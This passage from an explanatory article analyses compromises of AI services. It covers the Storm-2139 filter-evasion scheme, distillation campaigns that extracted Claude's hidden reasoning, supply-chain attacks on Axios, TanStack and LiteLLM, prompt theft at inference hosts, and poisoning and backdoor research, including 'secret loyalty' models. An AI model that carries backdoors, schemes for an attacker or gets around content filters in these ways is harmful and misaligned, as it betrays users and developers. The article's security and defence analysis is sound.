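# State-linked compromise of commercial AI services as a threat to their developers

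## What counts as a state-linked compromise of an AI service

A state-linked compromise of an AI service is a break-in to a commercial AI product, or a secret alteration of one, by a government or by people it directs, supports or knowingly tolerates. The products are chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, which a small number of companies train and sell to the public and other businesses. The developer of a compromised product must remove the intruder and may also have to answer to injured customers, courts and regulators for product behaviour it never intended, so the subject draws on computer security, liability law and international relations.

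People use "hacked" to describe very different events, such as a thief copying a model, a stranger running up charges on a customer's account, or a rival company asking a chatbot ten million questions and training its own model on the replies. Only some such events change what the product does for other users, and even fewer involve a government. Classifying them requires some idea of what the product consists of.

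### One request, there and back

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot which painkiller she can take with her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy rents the model behind the chatbot. The model's developer gathered training data (text and code, much of it from the public internet) and used it to set the model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The chatbot's answer comes from these weights rather than from a rule someone wrote about painkillers, which is why the policy researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, expect tampering with a model to be harder to find than tampering with ordinary software. A security tool can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned training data leaves only a learned behavior somewhere in the weights.

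Her question goes from the app to the pharmacy's server, which adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message (for example, "refer questions about prescription drugs to a pharmacist"). The server then sends both to the model through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against a group of alleged abusers describes the next steps in unusual detail for its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models from Microsoft's own data centres.

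Each request must carry a credential, often an API key, which on Azure is a random string of 52 letters and digits that identifies the paying customer. Safety filters, which are smaller models, check the incoming text for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content and grade it on four levels of severity. For image requests, the service also rewrites the prompt by default, partly to control how public figures appear. The servers hold the model's answer until the filters have checked it too, then send either the answer or an error message. Azure keeps prompts and answers for up to thirty days, unless the customer has permission to switch this off, and Microsoft staff can examine those flagged by its abuse monitoring. An investigator may therefore find no record at this layer of what the chatbot told someone six weeks ago.

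At least three companies have handled the woman's question (the pharmacy, the cloud host and the model's developer), and outside suppliers provide software libraries, logging tools and app stores. An attacker can start at any of these points, and where they start limits how far the damage spreads. Altered weights affect every customer of the model, while an altered system prompt makes the model give bad advice only to the pharmacy's customers, and the developer may never see it.

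### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers sort failures under three headings, which Banerjee and Aarne adapt to AI. One is confidentiality, which means keeping weights, training data, users' questions and the model's answers secret from unauthorized people. The most commonly feared failure of this kind is the theft of model weights. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports a smaller one that has already occurred. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's movements. That data went to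 an American company without the customer's knowledge, as far as Anthropic could tell.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, the weights or the surrounding software without authorization. Banerjee and Aarne cite a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text into public code repositories. R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, learned from that text, and users could then exploit what it had learned to get past its safety rules.

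Availability means that the service runs when people need it. The two researchers give only a hypothetical example, a denial-of-service attack on an AI data centre, which would flood it with traffic and leave no capacity for real users. They worry least about availability because an outage immediately costs the developer money, which gives it a strong reason to prevent one.

A compromise is unauthorised access to, or alteration of, an AI service or something it depends on. This covers most failures of confidentiality and integrity. It covers a failure of availability only when the attacker got inside to cause it, for instance by wiping servers. A flood of traffic from outside can harm a developer, but it isn't a compromise, because the attacker hasn't accessed or altered anything and the service gives the same answers as before once the flood stops.

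### What falls outside

"Unauthorised access" here means access to things the service doesn't make available to an ordinary customer, such as the model's weights, the filter settings or other people's conversations. Someone who steals a customer's password or key can do only what that customer could do, so the theft compromises the customer's account rather than the service.

Such thefts are common. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which is running models on somebody else's account. In one case that Anthropic investigated, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. None of this affected the model itself. The limit is less clear for fine-tuning, which is extra training that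 customers give a model for their own purposes. Azure's interfaces let customers do this, as well as upload files. If a thief used the pharmacy's credentials to retrain the pharmacy's version, its chatbot would be compromised but the developer's model would be unchanged.

Misuse means using a service for harmful ends through its normal interface, without altering it, and it can also be state-linked. Anthropic describes a group it labels GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage and which public reporting ties to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operators used Claude to write phishing campaigns, sort stolen mail and rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic counted more than twenty target organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies or firms in the drone trade. The espionage campaign run with Claude that Anthropic disclosed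 in November 2025 was also misuse. In both cases, the operators used Claude as a tool for their attacks, and it kept working as before for everyone else.

A pharmacy's chatbot may recommend the wrong painkiller because its training data included too little about painkillers, or because someone at the pharmacy wrote a careless system prompt. A person injured by such a product failure may not be able to tell it from sabotage.

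### How close the state has to be

Governments can be involved in hacking to different degrees. Ministry officers may do the hacking themselves, or the police may know who the hackers are and leave them alone. The standard scale is the ten-grade "spectrum of state responsibility" in *Beyond Attribution*, Jason Healey's 2012 paper for the Atlantic Council think tank. Healey argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and he proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens. He thought analysts were fixated on tracing the attacking machines, which rarely succeeds on a network built for anonymity.

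| Healey's grade | The government's part in the attack | State-linked, as used here |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop it | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to help, but cannot stop it | No |
| State-ignored | Knows of it and declines to act | Yes, tolerated |
| State-encouraged | Urges outsiders on as a matter of policy | Yes, supported |
| State-shaped | Gives outsiders some support | Yes, supported |
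| State-coordinated | Suggests operational details to outsiders | Yes, loosely directed |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | Yes, directed |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of the unit of its own forces that attacks | Yes, state-run but unauthorised |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Yes, state-run |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | Yes, state-run |

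Other definitions are stricter. The European think tank interface counts an operation as "state-backed" only if a state at least encouraged it, which excludes operations that a government merely tolerated. Lawyers use a stricter test still. In a statement collected by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, Canada takes the position that states are responsible for outsiders who act on their instruction or under their direction or control, so tolerance would not be enough.

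Healey's broad approach makes blame easier to assign because it requires less proof, but a developer who can show only that an attack came from a certain country has shown very little about what that country's government knew. The term "state-linked" is therefore close to uninformative unless it comes with a grade of state responsibility.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules forbid. Microsoft says the group, which it calls Storm-2139, made thousands of these images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and it seized a website under a court order. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

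Microsoft alleges that the scheme used two pieces of software. A program called de3u gave users a simple screen for typing prompts. A relay server disguised each request as an ordinary customer's call, forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key, and returned the finished image. The software also sent results to an address the key's owner had not chosen, tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts, and reported when a filter had refused a prompt, so that the group could work out how to get around the filters. It could also remove the embedded label that identified an image as made by Azure.

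Microsoft wrote in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that Storm-2139 "altered the capabilities of these services", which a reader could easily take to mean tampering with the model. Microsoft's legal complaint supports a weaker claim. The defendants altered their own requests and their own copies of the pictures, and another customer using the same model at the same time would have noticed no difference. Redirecting the output comes closest to compromising the service itself, since Azure is designed to prevent it. Microsoft also sues under the federal computer-crime statute, whose concept of unauthorised access is broader than the one used here. But in terms of what happened to the service, Storm-2139 compromised customers' accounts and then misused the model.

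Microsoft's account of the scheme describes criminals who resold access in tiers, and it describes no government involvement. Its chart of the network puts flags, including those of Iran, China and Russia, beside the aliases, but a flag only shows where Microsoft believes a person lives. The flags are not evidence of state involvement that could be graded on Healey's scale.

### The distillation accusations

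Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model at scale and against the competitor's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory ran nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.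 In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven laboratories and put Alibaba's exchanges at more than 151 million between May and July.

Anthropic's evidence is specific, but it comes from its own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It traced accounts to companies through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign and watched it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three accused companies had replied in public. When American accusations turned in July to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence. Anthropic's long September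 report came after that objection, as did OpenAI's charge against Moonshot, which Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Now that two developers have made the charge, it is harder to doubt that Moonshot harvested answers on a large scale. It is much less settled how much of any one model's ability came from those answers.

The harvesters asked Claude questions and kept the replies, which is misuse combined with fraud and did not change Claude itself. One technique is harder to classify. Instead of showing customers its raw reasoning, Claude returns a coded reference to it, which the service can look up in later calls. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. This gave them access that ordinary customers don't have, so by the rule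 above it counts as a narrow breach of confidentiality, though it did not alter anyone else's answers.

The evidence linking the campaigns to the Chinese state is thin. Anthropic attributes them to companies and presents no evidence that a government ordered or paid for them. Some of its findings even count against close state direction, because a state running the operation would be unlikely to send its own military's surveillance data to an American firm, though one part of a government often does not know what another is doing. The best argument for a link is that the state tolerates the campaigns. After several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation in September, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported the commerce ministry's response that distillation is common and neutral, that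 the allegations are groundless, and that China would retaliate if Washington moved against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported the same response. Defending a technique is different from knowingly tolerating fake accounts and stolen cards, and the ministry denied the facts. But it now knows of the accusation, and if the accounts are real and it continues to do nothing, "state-ignored" would become a fair description.

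### Four claims in one accusation

In the pharmacy example, the woman takes the painkiller the chatbot recommended and ends up in hospital. The developer makes four claims when it announces that a hostile state has attacked it.

1. A compromise happened.
2. The compromise caused the harm.
3. A state was behind it, in some stated degree.
4. The aim was to hurt the developer.

Each presupposes the one before. A state can of course be behind an intrusion that injures nobody, but then it is not behind the hospital visit, which is what the developer is being asked about. The probabilities multiply accordingly. If C, H, S and A stand for the four claims in order, then

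P(all four) = P(C) × P(H given C) × P(S given C and H) × P(A given C, H and S).

Someone who is 80 per cent sure at each of four steps should be about 41 per cent sure of the whole story.

People confuse these claims because the same facts seem to bear on all of them. A shocking answer can look like proof of tampering, although models that nobody has tampered with also give shocking answers. People can blame a confirmed break-in for whatever went wrong that week, although an intruder in the billing system has no influence on a model's advice about painkillers. They can also assume that an attacker works for the government of the country the attack came from, as a careless reader of Microsoft's chart could. Anthropic adds to the confusion by calling distillation an "attack", which suggests damage to the model being distilled.

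Strong evidence of a state link can also obscure the lack of a compromise. The state link is far better supported in the Russian espionage case than in Storm-2139 or the distillation campaigns, but nobody compromised Claude.

The fourth claim is the easiest to infer wrongly, because observers can see a developer's losses but not an attacker's purposes. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with an invented case, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American company's coding assistant so that it writes exploitable flaws into American software. The officers want access to banks, military systems and infrastructure, and they use the developer to get it. When the company finds out nine months later, there is a crisis, and Chinese AI firms take a good share of the world market. An observer who inferred the motive from who gained and who lost would wrongly conclude that the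 operation was meant to hurt a commercial rival.

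## Attacks through software suppliers and outside vendors

A company that sells an AI product writes only part of its software. Much of the rest comes from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that volunteers and companies publish for anyone to use. A pharmacy's app might use one package to send requests over the internet and another to draw its buttons, and each of those depends on other packages. An attacker who alters one popular package can run code inside thousands of companies at once, even if those companies guard their own systems well. This happened to OpenAI twice in six weeks in 2026.

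### How a package gets in

Packages sit in public registries, the largest of which are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Every program has a list of the packages it needs, often with a range of acceptable versions instead of an exact one. In an npm project, "^1.14.0" means 1.14.0 or any later version below 2.0. When somebody builds the program, a package manager reads the list, picks a version of each package that fits (usually the newest), and downloads it along with any other packages it depends on. At most companies, an automated build system does this many times a day. The cases below involve the build system GitHub Actions, which runs a fixed series of steps, called a workflow, whenever a programmer changes the code.

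An npm package can also carry an install script, which npm normally runs as soon as the download finishes, before anyone uses the package. The script has the same permissions as the person or workflow that started the installation. A workflow needs credentials, such as a token for reading the source code, a key for uploading the finished program, or a code-signing certificate, which proves that an application comes from its developer. A malicious script can find these and send them to an attacker within seconds. The company's own build system fetches and runs the script, so it doesn't have to get past the company's defences.

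### Axios, 31 March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript package for sending web requests. In *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), Datadog Security Labs counted 174,000 other npm packages that depend on it.

The attackers began about two weeks earlier by targeting the lead maintainer of Axios, Jason Saayman. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces his account. People posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, plausible channels and what he presumes were fake profiles of staff and other open-source maintainers. They then met with him by video on Microsoft Teams. He saw a message that something on his system was out of date and installed the missing item, thinking it had to do with Teams. The item was a remote access trojan, a program that gives someone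 else control of the computer, and the attackers used it to get into his npm account.

On 30 March the attackers published a package called plain-crypto-js, a doctored copy of a well-known encryption library. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* reports that it contained a script that ran on every installation. At 00:21 UTC the next day they released Axios 1.14.1, and at about 01:00 they released 0.30.4 for projects on the older branch. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reports that they left Axios's own code alone and added plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that Axios needs. Anyone reading the Axios source files for malware would therefore have found none.

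Outsiders noticed the compromise at around 01:00 and filed reports on the project's page. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports, having already changed its email address to lock him out. Another Axios collaborator spotted the deletions, warned users and contacted npm at 01:38. npm removed both versions at 03:15, when 1.14.1 had been available for just under three hours. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reported that security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

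During those three hours, a workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran version 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of its coding tool Codex. Based on when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job, OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but it gave no timings that an outsider could check. It still treated the certificate as stolen, hired a forensics firm, and on 10 April told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

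### What a stolen certificate would permit

Someone with OpenAI's certificate could sign their own program, and a Mac would accept it as OpenAI's work. Apple also examines signed apps and approves them for distribution, a check called notarization. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake app unless its user deliberately overrode the warning. Revoking the certificate would block new downloads and launches altogether, but it could also stop people from opening genuine OpenAI apps for the first time. OpenAI therefore gave users four weeks to update and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

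The signing certificate gives no access to the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A thief could use it to sign a fake ChatGPT app in OpenAI's name, but would have to persuade people to install it, and OpenAI warned users about installers that arrive through emails, advertisements and file-sharing links. The fake app could copy everything its user typed and show answers that OpenAI's model never produced, which would look to that user just like a compromised model.

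OpenAI found no sign that this happened. It recognised every notarization made under the old certificate, confirmed that nobody had altered its published software, and found no malware bearing its signature. The notarization record is good evidence against a convincing fake, because a fake would have needed Apple to notarize it to open without a warning. It is weaker evidence that nobody stole the certificate, because a thief could sign a file and never submit it to Apple.

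### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), written for the project, traces how attackers got in through TanStack's build system without needing to trick a maintainer.

On 10 May the attacker copied TanStack's source code, and the next morning proposed a change to the original, as anyone may do with open-source software. One of TanStack's workflows automatically measured how each proposed change would affect the size of the packages, and to do so it built and ran the attacker's code. That code put doctored files in the build cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time. TanStack had meant the measuring job to have read-only permissions, but those permissions don't prevent a job from writing to the cache. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it within the same minute, so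 that it looked like an abandoned edit.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the doctored files from the cache and ran them. The malware searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived token that npm accepts as proof that a release comes from TanStack, and used it to publish directly. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each. The malware also broke TanStack's tests, so the project's normal publishing step never ran. Linsley considers this lucky because it made the attack easier to notice. An outside researcher reported the attack about twenty minutes later. Because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove most of the malicious versions.

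OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, reports that the malware collected keys for Amazon and Google cloud services, tokens for GitHub and npm, and the SSH keys programmers use to log in to servers from the victim's computer. It sent them out through an encrypted messaging network, so defenders could not identify an attacker's server to block. If the victim maintained npm packages, the malware republished them with the same infection. The fake dependency that launched the malware was designed to fail afterward, so that npm would discard it and leave no trace in the usual folder.

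The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open, and the theft of "limited credential material" from those repositories. They held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products and, according to its answers to users, for Android as well. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen material. It replaced all the certificates, changed every credential in the affected repositories, restricted the release of new code for a time and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. It found no misuse of the credentials, no later intrusion that relied on them, no effect on customer data and no malware signed in its name.

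After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started phasing in a setting that blocks very new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download.

The TanStack and LiteLLM attacks have a different suspect from the Axios attack. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reported that the security company Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs linked the same group to the LiteLLM attack, and judged with "reasonable confidence" that the Axios attack was unrelated to that campaign. The attribution of the Axios attack to North Korea is therefore not evidence of state involvement in the other two.

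### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold API keys for several of them. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, reports that the first compromised version, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after, and PyPI quarantined both after about forty minutes.

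Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reports that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed what it would have collected, including SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command history and several kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner it ran in its build system to look for unsafe code. It paused its releases, and its *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system with isolated environments.

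As in the Storm-2139 case, an API key stolen this way compromises the customer's account and leaves the provider's model unchanged.

### Prompt theft at AI hosting firms

Some outside vendors run the model itself. Many companies rent models from specialised hosts called inference providers, and some reach those hosts through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers. If the pharmacy used a router, the woman's question about painkillers could pass through companies whose names the pharmacy never saw.

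The security company Dragos tested what happens to such requests, and its chief research officer published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working credentials, including keys to Amazon accounts that were empty. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt.

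Attackers were copying data inside three hosting firms, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detail on the largest theft, in which the thieves took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. They had prompts that the host had rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the thieves were copying traffic as it arrived. Within hours, they tried some of the keys that Dragos had planted in the requests. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the hosts at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, as Constantin also reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*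 (2026).

Some stolen prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag, which means the host should not store them. Even if the host complies, an intruder can still read the requests as they come in.

Other leaks in the study came from the sellers themselves, without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI computing offered the lowest prices, then logged and read what customers sent. One of them, on a home connection in France, manually tried to log in with passwords found in two prompts. Another added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt. This is the closest thing to tampering in the study, because it changes what the model reads and may change its answers.

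A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax said its own visits came from a security monitoring system that extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some automatically. An automatic scanner could account for many visits to links, but not for a person pasting one into a chat. Neither behaviour shows that a government was involved.

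OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removal of three hosts, which OpenRouter had still not named on 1 December. The company also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's access point for one model) and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

Several hosts disclosed incidents of their own that month:

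- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had put a credential into one of its public code repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reported that the credential opened a private store of prompt samples, mostly from four days in June and July, and that an intruder downloaded them.
- NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on its servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode.
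- A second incident at Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking product, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

The intruder at NEAR AI got closer than the others to the servers that produce the AI's answers. Anyone who can run code on such a server may be able to change the answers as well as read them, although NEAR AI described only access to data.

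| Incident | What the attackers reached | What they are not known to have reached | Change to a model or its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, at OpenAI | The workflow that signs its Mac apps, perhaps including the certificate | User data, API keys, published apps | OpenAI found none |
| TanStack, at OpenAI | Two employees' devices, some source code repositories, some credentials | Customer data, production systems, published apps | OpenAI found none |
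| LiteLLM | Secrets on machines that installed the two bad versions | Users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image | None known |
| Three hosts in the Dragos study | Customers' prompts and the credentials in them | OpenRouter's own systems | None known, but planted keys reveal only that someone read a prompt |
| Together AI | Stored samples of customers' prompts | Requests outside the stored samples | None known |
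| NEAR AI | One model server, about 100 users' account details, the data of 18 AI agents | Stored Private Chat conversations and uploaded files | None known, though the intruder could run code on the server |

### Which defences would have worked

**Pinned versions.** A company can tell its package manager to fetch one exact version of a package, ideally identified by a fingerprint of its contents. OpenAI traced its Axios incident partly to a workflow that didn't do this. The workflow referred to outside code by a floating tag, a label that the code's owner can move to something new. A workflow pinned to Axios 1.14.0 would not have fetched 1.14.1. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, quotes LiteLLM as saying that users of its official image were not affected because the image pins its packages. Pins have to be updated eventually, however, and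 a programmer who updated one to the newest TanStack release on the evening of 11 May would have installed the malware.

**Delayed updates.** The minimumReleaseAge setting makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a chosen age. It would have been the most effective defence against the three package attacks. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions within an hour, npm removed the malicious Axios versions within three hours, and a researcher exposed the TanStack malware in about twenty minutes, so even a delay of one or two days would probably have kept all of them out. The delay only works if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and an attacker could respond by writing malware that stays inactive for two weeks. Delaying every update would also leave a host exposed for longer to flaws like the one in SGLang, so urgent security fixes need a way around the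 delay.

**Build provenance records** are signed statements of which build system produced a package and from which source code, but they don't show whether that system was compromised. The genuine Axios 1.14.0 came through the project's build system, while attackers uploaded 1.14.1 directly from a hijacked account, without a record. A company that required one would have rejected 1.14.1. The same check would have accepted the TanStack malware, which came out of TanStack's real build system with valid records. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. TanStack had followed the standard security advice. Every maintainer used two-factor login, and the project had stopped using long-lived publishing tokens because they could be stolen.

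**Isolated signing.** A developer can keep its signing key on a separate system that runs no outside packages. The build system sends the finished app there and gets it back signed. In both OpenAI incidents, this would have kept the certificates out of the malware's reach and spared Mac users two updates, though it would not have kept the malware off OpenAI's machines. An isolated system will still sign whatever it receives, including an app that somebody has already tampered with, as happened to the software company SolarWinds in 2020.

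The TanStack advisory also suggests turning off install scripts, at least for a while. Doing so would also have stopped the Axios malware at its first step, though some legitimate packages need their scripts to work.

These measures protect a company from bad packages but do little for the pharmacy if a host leaks its customers' questions. Dragos advises customers to choose their hosts themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces, and check that privacy settings change where requests go. It also recommends planting fake credentials in their own prompts, as its researchers did, and treating any use of one as a break-in.

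## Tampering with training data, model weights and instructions

No one has reported that the break-ins at OpenAI's suppliers and at the AI hosting firms changed any model's answers to users. To change those answers, an attacker has to alter the model's training data, the resulting weights, or the instructions and filters that apply when it runs.

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of text, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, which is much shorter, the developer uses smaller, mostly private datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in pretraining data, but tampering with post-training data usually takes an insider or a stolen staff account. However, Banerjee and Aarne note that some developers train on users' ratings, so outsiders could coax bad answers out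 of a chatbot and then give them a thumbs-up.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so an attacker can sometimes change an answer by changing a web page, without compromising the service itself.

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text used in pretraining | None, beyond being able to publish online | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | At worst, train the model again from scratch |
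| Private post-training data | Usually an insider or a stolen staff account | As long as the model is in use | Repeat post-training from an earlier clean copy |
| Stored weights | Permission to write to the developer's or host's storage | Until someone replaces the file | Restore a verified copy |
| System prompt or filters | Permission to edit the settings | From the next request until someone changes them back | Restore the old settings |
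| Web pages a chatbot searches | None | While the page keeps turning up in searches | Block the site |

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between tampering that sabotages a model, for instance by making it less intelligent or more expensive to run, and tampering that subverts it, so that it serves the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to notice, because developers measure performance all the time. They also think it unlikely for now, since states have usually sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and AI was not yet central to either when they wrote.

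The mildest of three grades of subversion is a systematic political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. Removing it is harder, because a developer can't easily trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens. The second grade is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are already feasible, and give the jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator planted in DeepSeek's R1 as their real-world example.

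The most serious is a "secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation for this. But they add that the poisoning technique could be the same as for a simple backdoor, and that the obstacle is the model's own lack of ability. Their judgement therefore becomes outdated as models improve.

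### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

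The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then random gibberish. According to Anthropic, a partner in the study, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The team wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

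A hundred documents were not enough to do this reliably. With 250, it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

That is about one token in 620,000. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data, and the attack worked no better there. Smaller experiments showed a similar pattern. In one, the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

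This does not show that 250 web pages could compromise ChatGPT or Claude. Commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing nonsense on cue is about the simplest behaviour one could implant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to implant backdoors that insert unsafe code or get around safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken a different backdoor they implanted, which made a model switch from English to German.

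The researchers also put the poison into the training set themselves, which a real attacker can't do. Anthropic considers getting poisoned data into the training set the attacker's main difficulty. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee that a single page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Getting into the data and staying there

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of getting in through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers draw, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then simulated planting comments, without posting anything on real sites. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per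 cent of those passed the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

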